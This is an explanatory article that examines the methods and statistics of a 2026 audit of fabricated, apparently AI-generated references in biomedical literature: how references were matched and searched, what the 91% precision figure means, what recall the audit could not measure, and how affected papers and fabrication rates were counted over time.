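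Some evidence suggests that language models are poor judges of references. The Decoder notes that CiteAudit, an open-source citation checker, has shown that commercial models are bad at catching their own reference problems. But comparing two titles is easier than deciding from memory whether a paper exists, so the audit's model may well have done better. Without the model's name and instructions, nobody outside the team can repeat this step to check.

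### Searching for the title

In the fifth step, the system searches PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the titles of the references that remain after both filters. This is the first step that tests whether the cited work exists anywhere, not just whether it matches a particular record.

A database search usually returns a list of the closest titles, and the system has to decide whether any of them is the cited work. The similarity problem is harder here. The vitamin D title, which is genuine but shortened, scores only 0.5 against the full title of its paper. If the databases contained a paper called "Early weight-bearing after ankle fracture surgery in older adults," the fabricated ankle title would share seven words with it, out of ten different words in the two titles together, and score 0.7. The fabricated title would therefore score higher than the genuine one, even though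 it doesn't describe the paper it was compared with.

No threshold on this measure can separate the genuine vitamin D reference from the fabricated one. At a threshold of 0.5, the system matches both to real papers, and at 0.8 it matches neither and wrongly counts the vitamin D reference as fabricated.

Such near misses are realistic because chatbots often merge pieces of real references into new ones. In a Nature feature, Joe Shockman of the company Grounded AI calls these "Frankenstein" citations.

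Comparing the authors and year should help. The vitamin D reference would normally name the trial's authors, while the ankle reference would name people who did not write the weight-bearing paper. But many fabricated references, like those found in the audit, name real researchers in the field, so a fabricated reference may name the right people by chance. In preprints from arXiv, an archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than others to match an existing publication profile. That difference helps to describe a large group of references but is too weak to show whether a single reference is fabricated.

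According to The Decoder, the test at this stage was whether the listed title could be found. It is unclear from the accounts what the audit's system counted as a match, or whether it checked anything besides the title.

### The verdict

In the final step, as Practical Neurology describes it, the search result alone decides between a fabricated reference and a reference error.

If the search works correctly, it finds the vitamin D trial under another PMID, and the audit counts that reference as a reference error. The search finds no paper with the ankle title, so the audit counts that reference among the 4,046. The procedure had already ended for the blood pressure reference at the second step.

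The system therefore calls a reference fabricated only if its title doesn't fit the record behind its identifier and is also missing from the databases. Badalova and Mayr include both conditions in their summary of the audit, but The Decoder mentions only the second, which makes the definition sound broader than it was in practice. The system would not search for an invented title that was similar enough to the record behind its PMID, even if no paper with that title existed.

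The first condition, a mismatched identifier, would not have been enough on its own to show that a reference was fabricated, because references to real papers often have wrong identifiers. In one test described in the Nature feature, 45% of the references to genuine publications contained errors, often incorrect or invalid DOIs. Kathryn Weber-Boer, director of scientometrics at the London company Digital Science, told Nature that AI invents DOIs for otherwise genuine references as well as for fabricated ones.

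The accounts don't include the number of reference errors, which would show how often the search changed the outcome.

### Real works that no database has

If the database search misses a work that exists, the audit wrongly counts the reference to it as fabricated.

Even four large databases do not contain every work a paper might cite. Zhao and colleagues point out that scientific papers cite a very wide range of sources, including news outlets and journals in other languages, and that the resulting false alarms often have to be checked by hand. Badalova and Mayr also warn that real but unindexed works limit what either audit can establish.

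The PMID requirement removes most of this danger, because references to works outside PubMed rarely have a PMID. If a paper is in PubMed and the reference has the right PMID, the title should match at the second step, so no search is needed.

The matching software that gives PMIDs to fabricated references can still cause a real reference to be judged fabricated. Suppose an author reads an article in a small Brazilian journal and cites it with its Portuguese title translated into English. The software finds a PubMed record with a similar journal name and the same volume and page, and attaches that record's PMID to the reference. The titles don't match, so the system flags the reference. The search for the title also fails, because the databases either lack the article or list it only in Portuguese. Under the audit's rule, the reference then counts as fabricated.

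A search can also miss a work that the database contains. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article tried the Google Scholar links that The Lancet's website provides for the audit letter's own ten references, and reported that two returned no matching articles. This is one reader's observation, and a failed link shows only that one automatic query found nothing. But it illustrates how much a search result depends on the wording of the query, and the accounts do not describe the queries that the audit used.

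### Fabricated works that Google Scholar lists

The opposite mistake is to count a nonexistent work as real. PubMed and Crossref mostly hold records that publishers supply, so a citation alone doesn't create a record there. Google Scholar also lists works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, which helps with old books and articles that nobody has put online. But a work invented by a chatbot can be listed the same way, so a listing there doesn't prove that the work exists.

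According to The Slop News, a website that summarised the reaction to the audit in Nature's *Surge in fake citations uncovered by audit* (2026), Weber-Boer said that some fabricated references appear in Google Scholar without leading back to any genuine publication. She regards this as a reason to think the audit undercounts fabricated references.

The ankle reference shows how the audit could miss a fabricated reference. A chatbot invents the paper, and an author cites it. Google Scholar processes the author's reference list and creates an entry for the paper despite finding no such paper. When the audit later searches for the title, it finds a perfect match, so the system treats the work as existing under another identifier and classes the reference as a reference error.

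The entry could come from the paper being checked, in which case the fabricated reference would be used as evidence that the cited work exists. If Google Scholar created an entry for every work it could not find, and the team accepted them all, the team would have found hardly any fabricated references. So either Google Scholar creates these entries only some of the time, or the team had a way of discounting them.

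Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar returned a clearly matching record or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with the same title. Requiring several papers prevents a fabricated reference from being accepted only because the paper being checked cites it. But the rule still accepts an invented work that several papers cite, perhaps because their authors copied it from one another or because a chatbot suggested it to each of them. The accounts of the Lancet audit include no comparable rule.

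Phantom entries could also make the rise since 2023 look steeper than it was. A fabricated reference published in 2023 had about three years to acquire a Google Scholar entry before the audit ended, while one published in February 2026 had a few weeks at most. If older fabrications were more likely to have entries, the audit would have missed more of them. This is an inference, and no account includes the data needed to estimate the size of the effect.

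Topaz told Nature, according to The Slop News, that his team's numbers are "conservative underestimates" and a lower bound. The audit did miss some fabricated references because of phantom entries and its filters. But it also counted some real works as fabricated when the search failed to find them, so "lower bound" is too strong. The total is probably still an underestimate, because a real work is miscounted only if it receives a wrong PMID and is then not found in any of four databases, while a fabricated one can be missed at any of several steps.

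Checking by hand would correct only one of the two mistakes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, describes how Sakai and colleagues audited conference papers on language processing by matching titles automatically and then checking suspicious references by hand. They found 20 affected papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, few enough for people to examine. Checking the Lancet team's 4,046 references would also be manageable, taking one person about 340 hours at five minutes each, but the accounts mention human review of only 500 records.

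Such a review would catch real works that the system had wrongly classed as fabricated. It would miss the ankle reference if Google Scholar had a phantom entry for it, because the system would already have classed it as a reference error. To find such references, someone would have to sample the reference errors, open their Google Scholar entries and check whether the papers exist.

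## How accurate the checking system was

The team tested its system by asking human reviewers to judge 500 entries. CIDRAP reports a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of the references the system classed as fabricated really were. Recall is a separate measure, the share of all fabricated references that the system found.

| | The work does not exist | The work exists |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as fabricated | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
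| Not classed as fabricated | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a set of references contains ten fabricated ones, and a system flags eight references, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One that flagged a single reference in the whole archive, correctly, would have a precision of 100% and a recall close to zero.

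### Who judged the 500 entries, and which entries they were

The Slop News reports that three independent reviewers examined 500 flagged references. Academic Jobs' *AI Tools Generating Over 4,000 Fake Citations in Biomedical Research Papers* also mentions three people and calls them experts. Neither is a strong source (The Slop News describes itself as an AI newsroom), but Topaz told 林 that independent human reviewers had checked the results.

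The 91% is an estimate of precision only if the 500 sampled references had all been flagged, and they very probably had. A random sample of 500 from all 97.1 million would have had about a 2% chance of including even one of the 4,046, and would have shown nothing about precision. Practical Neurology also lists as a limitation that the validation estimated precision but not recall, as one would expect if every sampled entry had been flagged.

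It is less clear at which stage the system had flagged the sampled references. It may have flagged them as soon as their titles failed to match the PubMed record, or only after the filters and the database search. If the team took its sample before the search, the 91% would describe a different group from the final 4,046. CIDRAP reports the 91% as the precision of the whole system, which suggests that the reviewers judged final verdicts.

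林 uses a Chinese word that means accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. If all 500 entries were classed as fabricated, accuracy and precision are the same. In a mixed sample they could differ. For example, if 250 references were flagged and 250 were cleared, 45 mistakes would give an accuracy of 91%, but the precision would be only 82% if all 45 were among the flagged references.

None of these accounts mentions masking, which here would mean hiding the system's results from the reviewers. Reviewers who know that the system has flagged a reference as fabricated may stop searching for it sooner. Masking would also have been hard because the sample contained only flagged references, so anyone who knew how the team had chosen it would know every result. Including some references that the system had cleared would have solved this.

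### How 91% became "seven out of ten"

The Slop News writes that the reviewers confirmed the finding in "roughly seven out of ten cases," and Academic Jobs gives "70% accuracy." If the precision were 70%, about 1,210 of the 4,046 references would be misclassified, instead of 364.

The 91% figure is much better supported, since CIDRAP reports it and Topaz gave it himself in his interview with 林. The two lower figures may also come from the same source, because both articles quote the same outside expert, Kathryn Weber-Boer. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook a measure of agreement between the reviewers for the share of references they confirmed. This is an inference, because none of these accounts reports how well the reviewers agreed.

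The usual measure for three or more reviewers is Fleiss' kappa. It corrects for the fact that people will often agree by chance, especially when nearly all the items belong in one category. The calculation starts with the share of reviewer pairs who agree about each reference:

Pᵢ = (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ² − n) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of reviewers, and nᵢⱼ is the number who put reference i in category j. The average of Pᵢ over all references is the observed agreement, P̄. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all votes. Kappa is then

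κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

The agreement score equals 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In this invented example, three reviewers judge ten references that a system has classified as fabricated.

| Number of references | Votes for "fabricated" | Votes for "real" | Pairs who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
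| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

The observed agreement is (9 × 1 + 1/3) / 10 = 0.933. Of the 30 votes, 26 are for "fabricated" and 4 for "real," so the chance agreement is (26/30)² + (4/30)² = 0.769. That gives

κ = (0.933 − 0.769) / (1 − 0.769) = 0.71.

The reviewers judged nine of the ten references to be fabricated by majority vote, so the system's precision is 90%. The kappa of 0.71 measures how much the reviewers agreed with one another beyond chance, so it does not mean that they confirmed about seven in ten references as fabricated.

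Real studies show the same gap. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers sorted chatbots' citations into categories such as verifiable and fabricated. They agreed on 80.9% of 157 records, but Cohen's kappa, the version of the measure for two reviewers, was 0.702. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026) used software to pair papers with later papers that cite them. Of the pairs the software accepted, 91% proved valid, but the kappa for the human check was 0.76.

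Kappa also can't be converted into precision. If the three reviewers had agreed unanimously that five of the ten references were fabricated and five were real, kappa would be 1, but precision would be only 50%.

Agreement among the reviewers still affects how much the 91% can be trusted, because the system was marked against their judgement. In the example, the precision is 90% if two votes are enough to confirm a fabrication and 80% if all three are needed. The accounts of the audit do not explain how the team settled disagreements.

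### What 91% means for the total

Applied to the 4,046 references, a precision of 91% implies about 3,680 true fabrications and 364 references to works that do exist.

The 91% comes from a sample, so chance alone could have made it somewhat too high or too low. On the assumption that all 500 entries were a random sample of the references finally classed as fabricated, the usual approximate 95% interval is

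0.91 ± 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 500) = 0.91 ± 0.025,

or 88.5% to 93.5%. The Wilson method, which works better for shares close to 0 or 100%, gives 88.2% to 93.2%. On that range, between about 3,570 and 3,770 of the 4,046 are true fabrications, and between about 275 and 480 are not. The real interval would be slightly narrower, because the reviewers would have seen about an eighth of the whole group.

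If only half of the entries were flagged references, the interval would widen to about 87% to 94%. Either interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for mistakes by the reviewers. Like the system, they could fail to find an obscure but genuine article, particularly if they searched the same four databases.

Even at the low end, the great majority of the 4,046 references are fabricated. The remaining error matters more to individual authors than to the overall estimate. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checking procedure for medical journals in which a failed automated match prompts a manual review and does not count as proof of fabrication. If the 500 entries all came from the final group, about 3,550 of the 4,046 references had no manual review. That is acceptable for estimating a total, but a journal would need to check each reference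 itself before correcting or retracting a paper.

### Why the test could not measure recall

The reviewers could count how many of the 500 flagged references in their sample were wrongly classed, but they could not use that sample to estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught, because it included none of the fabricated references that the system had missed.

The reverse problem occurs in library science. *Development and validation of a geographic search filter for PubMed* describes a test set that contains only relevant references. Such a set can show how many relevant references a search finds, but not how precise the search is, because there are no irrelevant references for it to return by mistake.

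Checking a random sample of the references that the system cleared would not work either, because missed fabrications are too rare. If the system had caught half of the fabricated references, it would have missed about 3,680 among the 97.1 million it checked, or one in 26,400. At five minutes per reference, a reviewer would need about 2,200 hours on average to find one.

A better sample would focus on references where the audit is likely to have missed fabrications. The team could draw separate samples from the references that the fixed rules removed, those that the language model cleared, those classed as reference errors, and those that narrowly passed the title comparison. Reviewers would count the fabrications in each sample, and the team would scale each count up to the size of its group. For example, if the audit had produced 20,000 reference errors and reviewers found 8 fabrications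 in a sample of 400, that would suggest about 400 missed fabrications in that group.

*Where Research Ideation Begins* used this approach on the pairs that its software had rejected. After weighting the samples by the size of each group, it estimated a recall of 64%, with an interval of 58% to 70%. Checking only the accepted pairs, 91% of which were valid, would not have revealed that the software missed about a third of the valid pairs.

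Another option is to run the system on references whose status is already known. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a collection for this purpose, including 2,889 correct and 467 fake references taken from real manuscripts and public databases. When they tested the checker sold by GPTZero, a company known for detecting AI-written text, it caught 338 of the 467 fakes, a recall of 72%. They also count a real paper cited with the wrong authors or journal as fake, so the 72% is not the recall for nonexistent works alone. A comparable test of the Lancet system would need invented references that carry the PMIDs of real papers, because these are the only fabrications it could detect.

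Without a figure for recall, one can only calculate what different values would imply. The true number of fabrications among the checked references is

true total = 4,046 × precision / recall.

| Recall | Fabricated references among those checked | Missed by the system | Share of checked references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 4,046 | 364 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 50% | about 7,360 | about 3,680 | 1 in 13,200 |
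| 20% | about 18,400 | about 14,700 | 1 in 5,300 |

If recall were also 91%, false positives and missed cases would cancel out and the published total would be right. If recall is lower, the total is too low. Recall above 91%, which would make the total too high, seems unlikely, because even the hypothetical 5% losses at each of the four steps described earlier would give a recall of 81% and a true total of about 4,500. This validation could not have ruled out a recall as low as 20%, although there is no evidence that it is that low.

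All of these totals leave out any fabrications among the 28.5 million references without a PMID.

### Five other checkers on a small test

Badalova and Mayr's test used 104 references from three documents that they had first checked by hand. Of these references, 33 were problematic. The precision and recall below come from their published counts of right and wrong verdicts.

| Tool | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall |
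|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2 | 48% | 94% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 15 | 47% | 55% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 4 | 51% | 88% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 9 | 31% | 73% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1 | 47% | 97% |

Four of the tools were right about half the time when they flagged a reference. HalRef did no better than a program that flags everything, which would have had 32% precision (33 of 104) and 100% recall.

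HalluCiteChecker raised few false alarms, but it also flagged the fewest references overall, so it was not noticeably more precise than CheckIfExist or RefChecker. RefChecker had the highest recall. It follows up suspicious cases with a web search assisted by a language model, which may have helped, but the test did not measure the effect of that step separately.

These figures are rough. With only 33 problematic references, the 95% interval for RefChecker's recall runs from about 85% to over 99%. One document supplied 26 of the 33, so the results depend heavily on the kinds of fault it contained. Badalova and Mayr also counted wrong titles, mismatched authors and incorrect DOIs as problems, a much broader category than nonexistent works.

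The Lancet system's 91% and the best tool's 51% are not directly comparable. The tools had no PMIDs to work from, and precision depends on how common fabricated references are, which differed greatly between the two tests.

### Precision changes with the number of fakes

Almost a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test were problematic, whereas the audit classed only about one in 24,000 as fabricated.

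If p is the share of references that are fabricated, r the recall and f the share of sound references wrongly flagged, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

An imaginary checker finds 97% of fabrications and wrongly flags one sound reference in 1,000, far fewer than any of the five tools. The table shows its results on a set like Badalova and Mayr's and on a set as large as the audit's, assuming the second set contains 4,046 fabrications.

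| | 104 references, 33 fabricated | 97.1 million references, 4,046 fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 32 | 3,925 |
| False positives | 0.07 | 97,096 |
| Precision | 99.8% | 3.9% |

The checker has the same error rates in both cases, but its precision falls from nearly perfect to under 4% because the second set contains far more sound references for every fabricated one. With its error rates from the small test, RefChecker would wrongly flag about 49 million of the audit's references, and only about one in 12,500 of its flags would be correct.

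A tool can therefore have high precision on a test set full of fakes and still be useless for screening ordinary papers. Recall and the false-alarm rate are better guides because neither depends directly on how common fakes are. They can still change if fakes become more convincing or genuine references become harder to look up.

The audit's 91% figure avoids this problem if the 500 entries came from its final results. Those results already reflect how rare fabricated references are in the papers the audit covered, so the 91% would apply directly to the 4,046. It might not apply to another collection of papers, or to each year within this one, since fabrications were much rarer in 2023 than in 2026.

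### Can anyone else check the result?

Ella Flemyng of Cochrane complained to Retraction Watch about the lack of detail on methods, but acknowledged that the team had validated its approach on 500 records and discussed the main limitations. She also questioned "how reproducible and transparent the overall process is."

Her criticism seems fair. The 91% may be right, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how the team chose the 500 entries and how the reviewers searched for each work. If 91% of the 500 entries were correct, the reviewers rejected about 45, and it is unclear from the accounts whether the team removed those from the 4,046. It would also help to know why the system got them wrong. If most were foreign-language articles, for example, the system would be less reliable for papers that cite many such articles.

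Retraction Watch quotes Topaz on several subjects but prints no reply from him to Flemyng. The closest he came to a reply was in June, when he told 林 that the team had used several layers of checks, including a language model and the human reviewers, to reach 91%. He outlined the process but gave none of the details Flemyng said were missing.

The Lancet does not appear to have answered her either. Sabine Kleinert, the deputy editor responsible for research integrity at the Lancet journals, discussed the audit in July with 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. She said that existing tools cannot always reliably identify highly realistic AI-generated citations, and that her editors investigate any reference that raises doubts. She was referring to the tools journals use to screen manuscripts and did not discuss the accuracy of the audit's system.

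Another team could download the same papers from PMC, but it would need the code, the matching threshold and the language model's instructions to repeat the audit exactly. The code, which the auditors developed with help from Claude, would also be worth examining because a small programming mistake could affect thousands of verdicts.

The Slop News writes that the detection system "is now available" but gives no details, and none of the other accounts mentions a release of the code or data. The University of Eastern Finland mentions only an interactive website that presents the findings. Academic Jobs says this site ranks publishers by their rates of fake references, but Retraction Watch reports that the site does not name the publishers with the highest rates. Topaz declined to give Retraction Watch the rates for individual publishers, saying that a raw comparison would mislead unless it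 accounted for the number and types of papers each publishes.

No public list of all 2,810 affected papers is mentioned either, although one may exist. At least one paper can be identified, because a commenter on the Retraction Watch article noticed that the letter cites it as its eighth reference. Caution about naming the others is reasonable, since a list based on the automatic verdicts would wrongly accuse some authors.

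That concern applies less to the 500 entries people have already reviewed. Badalova and Mayr put their 104 hand-checked references in Zenodo, a public data repository, so anyone can dispute a verdict or test a new tool on them. If Topaz's team also published its 500 entries and each reviewer's vote there, other researchers could recalculate the precision and the kappa, and search for the missing works themselves.

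## How affected papers were counted

Topaz and colleagues counted a paper as affected if it had at least one fabricated reference, and counted it once however many it had. One urinary surgery paper had 18, so it adds 18 to the total of 4,046 fabricated references but only one to the total of 2,810 affected papers.

| Fabricated references in the paper | Papers | Share of affected papers |
|---|---|---|
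| One or two | 2,564 | 91.2% |
| Three or more | 246 | 8.8% |
| All affected papers | 2,810 | 100% |

Over the whole period, 2,810 of 2,471,758 papers, or about one in 880, had at least one fabricated reference, although the share rose steeply over time. Affected papers had an average of 1.44 fabricated references each.

Two news reports misstate these figures. Columbia Nursing and Practical Neurology both give 4,046 fabricated references, but Retraction Watch gives 4,406, almost certainly because two digits were swapped. The 2,564 papers with one or two fabricated references make up 91% of all affected papers, but CIDRAP gives 2,564 as the total number affected.

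The published figures don't separate papers with one fabricated reference from papers with two, but the totals imply that at least 1,835 papers, or 65% of those affected, have exactly one. The 246 papers with three or more contain at least 753 fabricated references, counting 18 in the urinary surgery paper and three in each of the other 245. That leaves at most 3,293 for the remaining 2,564 papers, so at most 729 of those can have two. By the same arithmetic, the 246 papers contain between 19% and 37% of all the fabricated references.

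Many of the 2,810 papers are on the list because of a single reference, so one wrong verdict is often enough to include a paper by mistake. If the 9% of verdicts that were wrong were randomly distributed, roughly 170 to 230 of the papers would contain no fabricated references.

### Two cases and what they suggest about origin

The urinary surgery paper appeared in an open-access cancer journal in 2025. It was about how to join the ureters, which carry urine from the kidneys, to a piece of bowel. All 18 fabricated references were dated 2023 or 2024, according to CIDRAP.

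A language model is the most likely source. It can produce 18 plausible titles on a narrow subject in seconds. A person would have to invent each one, and could pad a reference list more easily by copying real references from another paper. But the pattern does not show who used the model or whether the authors knew that the works did not exist. The user could have been an author, a hired writer or a paper mill.

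Topaz and colleagues picked this paper because it was extreme, so it is weak evidence about the other 2,809. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) lists other extreme cases, including a paper in an academic ethics journal with 19 nonexistent references out of 29 and an article on digestive diseases with 12 out of 14.

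Topaz said in Columbia Nursing's release, without giving numbers, that other papers already cite some of the 18 works and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

The other case is a group of 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025, with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references. Topaz said that batches like this worry him more than any single paper.

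The papers average about 1.4 fabricated references each, close to the figure for all affected papers. An editor who saw only one of these papers would probably assume an honest mistake. The pattern appears only when someone compares papers by the same authors.

Topaz and colleagues call the pattern consistent with a paper mill. Two people are unlikely to be experts in gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided nanovaccines and gut bacteria, and 11 papers in one journal in one year is a lot. However, CIDRAP describes those topics as the subjects of the fabricated references, and a surgeon writing broadly about the future of the field might cite work on all of them. Two prolific authors who used a chatbot carelessly would leave the same traces as a mill. Evidence that someone had sold authorship places would help distinguish the two explanations, but a reference audit doesn't collect it. Even if a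 mill wrote all 11 papers, they are only 0.4% of the affected papers, so the case can't show how much of the problem comes from mills.

### Are reviews really worse?

Topaz and colleagues report a fabrication rate 57% higher in review articles than in other papers (16.7 versus 10.6 per 10,000 papers). These figures don't fit a count of fabricated references, although 林's interview presents them that way and "fabrication rate" elsewhere in the audit means fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

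The rate for all papers must be an average of the rate for reviews and the rate for other papers, weighted by how common each type is. If w is the share of papers that are reviews,

overall rate = 16.7 × w + 10.6 × (1 − w).

The overall rate is known for both measures, so the equation gives the share of reviews that each reading would require.

| What 16.7 and 10.6 count | Overall rate per 10,000 papers | Required share of reviews |
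|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 16.4 | 95% |
| Affected papers | 11.4 | 13% |

Reviews cannot make up 95% of the biomedical literature. Even in one heavily reviewed area of cancer research, *Worldwide research trends on the tumor immunometabolism–cancer immunotherapy nexus* counted 1,189 reviews and 2,324 research articles in the database Scopus, so reviews were about a third of the total. A 13% share across all of biomedicine is believable, so the two figures are almost certainly rates of affected papers, meaning that 16.7 of every 10,000 reviews had at least one fabricated reference, compared with 10.6 of every 10,000 other papers.

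This is an inference from the published totals, and Topaz and colleagues have not stated it. The inference would fail if they compared only some of the papers, for example by leaving out papers of unclear type, because the two rates would then not have to average out to the overall rate.

If the inference is right, the corpus contains about 311,000 reviews, and about 520 of them were affected, along with about 2,290 papers of other types. So roughly four in five affected papers are not reviews, even though reviews were affected at a higher rate.

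Counting affected papers also makes the comparison sensitive to the length of reference lists. A paper with 100 references has more chances to include a fabricated one than a paper with 30, even if both authors are equally careful. If each reference has the same small chance q of being fabricated, independently of the others, the chance that a paper with n references has at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

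which is very close to n × q when q is tiny. Doubling the list then nearly doubles the chance that the paper is affected.

Reviews have longer reference lists. In the cancer field above, the median review cited 136 references and the median research article 50. If those lengths held throughout biomedicine, each reference in an ordinary paper would need about a 1 in 47,000 chance of being fabricated to produce the observed 10.6 affected papers per 10,000. With the same chance per reference, 28.8 per 10,000 reviews would be affected, but the audit found only 16.7. A reference in a review would then be less likely to be fabricated than one in another kind of paper, even though reviews were 57% more likely to be affected.

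If other papers have 50 references each, reviews would need about 79 to match them per reference. With more than that, reviews do better per reference, and with fewer they do worse. This calculation shows only that list length could explain the whole gap, because the cancer field may not be typical and its medians include references without PMIDs, which the audit did not check.

List length would matter less if fabricated references came mainly from a few careless authors. Someone who lets a chatbot write a whole reference list will probably end up with a fabricated reference whether the list has 50 entries or 136. The higher figure for reviews could then mean that their authors rely on chatbots more. Topaz also offers this explanation. He told 林 that researchers most often turn to AI to summarise large amounts of literature, and that fabricated references are also easier to miss in a long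 list.

Dividing the number of fabricated references by the number of checked references, separately for reviews and for other papers, would show whether references in reviews are more likely to be fabricated. Topaz and colleagues should have the data to do this. For someone about to rely on a review, though, the share of affected reviews is still more useful, because it is the chance that the review contains at least one fabricated reference.

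It would also help to know what kind of reviews these were. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told Retraction Watch that she shares the team's concern and stressed the need for full systematic reviews, in which researchers search the literature by a set method. Review articles normally also include looser overviews of a subject. Fabricated references may be much more common in these overviews, since systematic reviewers work from database search results and have less need to ask a chatbot for sources.

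### What 98.4% without publisher action means

When the team did the audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. They had acted on about 45. Retraction Watch reports that the team checked this in the Retraction Watch Database, a collection of retraction records, and in other sources, which it does not name. Topaz told 林 that the 98.4% had been neither corrected nor retracted.

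Such a check can miss corrections. Resnik and Hosseini point to research on "stealth corrections," in which journals change a published article without saying so. If a journal removed a fabricated reference this way, there would be no notice to find. The count of 45 papers may also overstate the response to fabricated references, since publishers could have retracted some of them for other reasons.

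The 98.4% is better evidence that publishers had not noticed the fabricated references than that they refused to act on them. The team measured publisher action at the time of the audit, when many of these references had probably never been noticed. Most of the affected papers were also recent. If the papers in the corpus appeared at an even pace, the yearly shares imply that about three-quarters of the affected ones came out after the start of 2025, less than 14 months before the audit ended.

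A fake reference can go uncorrected even after it is publicized. In November 2025, a paper in DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences, a Springer Nature journal, cited a nonexistent Nature article attributed to a Retraction Watch cofounder. Retraction Watch reported in *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) that the journal still had not updated the paper a year later.

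Publishers have clearer rules for manuscripts than for published papers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts back to their authors if they contain concerning references, and usually rejects them if such references make up more than a small proportion of the total or substantially damage the paper's integrity. Sabine Kleinert told 林 that the Lancet journals reject a manuscript with inappropriate hallucinated references even after initially accepting it. She added that the publishing world still needs to agree on how to handle these references once someone finds them.

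Topaz thinks cleaning up published papers is the hardest of his team's recommendations to carry out. He told 林 that screening millions of old papers and issuing corrections is expensive, and that no institution wants to take full responsibility for it.

### Should every fabricated reference count the same?

Mohammad Hosseini objects that the audit counts incidental and essential references alike. He and David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, had drawn this distinction two months before the audit appeared. They argue that most references give credit, supply background or justify a method, and that a paper's findings do not depend on them. In review articles and studies of publication patterns, however, the cited works can be the data.

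They give the example of a review of drug side effects that reports a particular reaction in five of 100 articles. If none of those five articles exists, the review's author has in effect made up data. An invented reference in the opening paragraph of a laboratory study is still poor scholarship, but removing it would not change the results.

The distinction matters legally in the United States, where federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The rules cover reckless acts as well as deliberate ones. Resnik and Hosseini argue that authors are reckless if they know that chatbots invent sources but use a chatbot's references as data without checking them. They limit this argument to references that serve as data, and they concede that treating any reference as data is a new reading of the rules.

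The audit gives only a rough idea of how many cases might qualify as misconduct. On the inference above, about 520 of the affected papers, fewer than one in five, were reviews, and some of the fabricated references in those reviews will have been background. A few studies of publication patterns would add to the count. Even so, on Resnik and Hosseini's argument, most of the 2,810 papers would call for a correction rather than a misconduct case.

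Topaz largely agrees with them about the remedy. He told Retraction Watch that a journal should retract a paper when fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and gave the urinary surgery paper as an example. For papers with one or two fabricated references incidental to the main findings, he thinks correction and transparency "may be more proportionate than retraction."

In the commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, call for journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They argue that authors are responsible for everything in their papers and that retractions might make others check more carefully. One commenter on the Retraction Watch article, who reports finding such references in manuscripts almost weekly, argues that an invented reference proves the authors never read what they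 cited. This is a good reason to distrust the rest of a paper, even when the reference is trivial, but a weaker reason for automatic retraction, since an author who cites a real paper after glancing at its abstract hasn't read it either.

Topaz supports his milder approach by noting that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. That figure doesn't show what the references were used to support. One fabricated reference could be a paper's only support for a drug dose, while four in another paper's introduction might not affect its conclusions. Someone would have to read the sentences that cite these references to find out how many of the 2,564 papers need only a correction. Jung and colleagues advise editors to weigh how frequent an error is, how much it matters to the paper and whether it looks deliberate, but the audit measured only frequency.

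## How the rate was measured over time

Fabricated references were much rarer in 2023 than in early 2026, so the overall figure of one affected paper in 880 describes neither period well. Topaz and colleagues tracked the change with two measures, which are easy to confuse because both divide by the number of papers published in the period:

affected-paper share = papers with at least one fabricated reference / all papers

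fabrication rate = 10,000 × fabricated references / all papers

Suppose 10,000 papers come out in one quarter. Three of them have one fabricated reference each, and a fourth has seven. The affected-paper share is 4 in 10,000, or one in 2,500, but the fabrication rate is 10 per 10,000 papers. The share is the chance that a randomly chosen paper has at least one fabricated reference, while the rate also depends on how many each affected paper contains.

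Practical Neurology gives figures for both measures. The third column below converts the shares in the second.

| Period | Affected-paper share | Affected papers per 10,000 | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2024 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 2025, whole year | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | not reported |
| 2025, last quarter | not reported | not reported | 51.3 |
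| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

### Where "twelvefold" comes from

The best-known claim about the audit is that fabrication rose more than twelvefold. That describes the fabrication rate:

51.3 / 4 = 12.8

The share of affected papers rose less. It was 1 in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. The 2025 share was 6.2 times the 2023 share, and the early 2026 share was 10.2 times the 2023 share.

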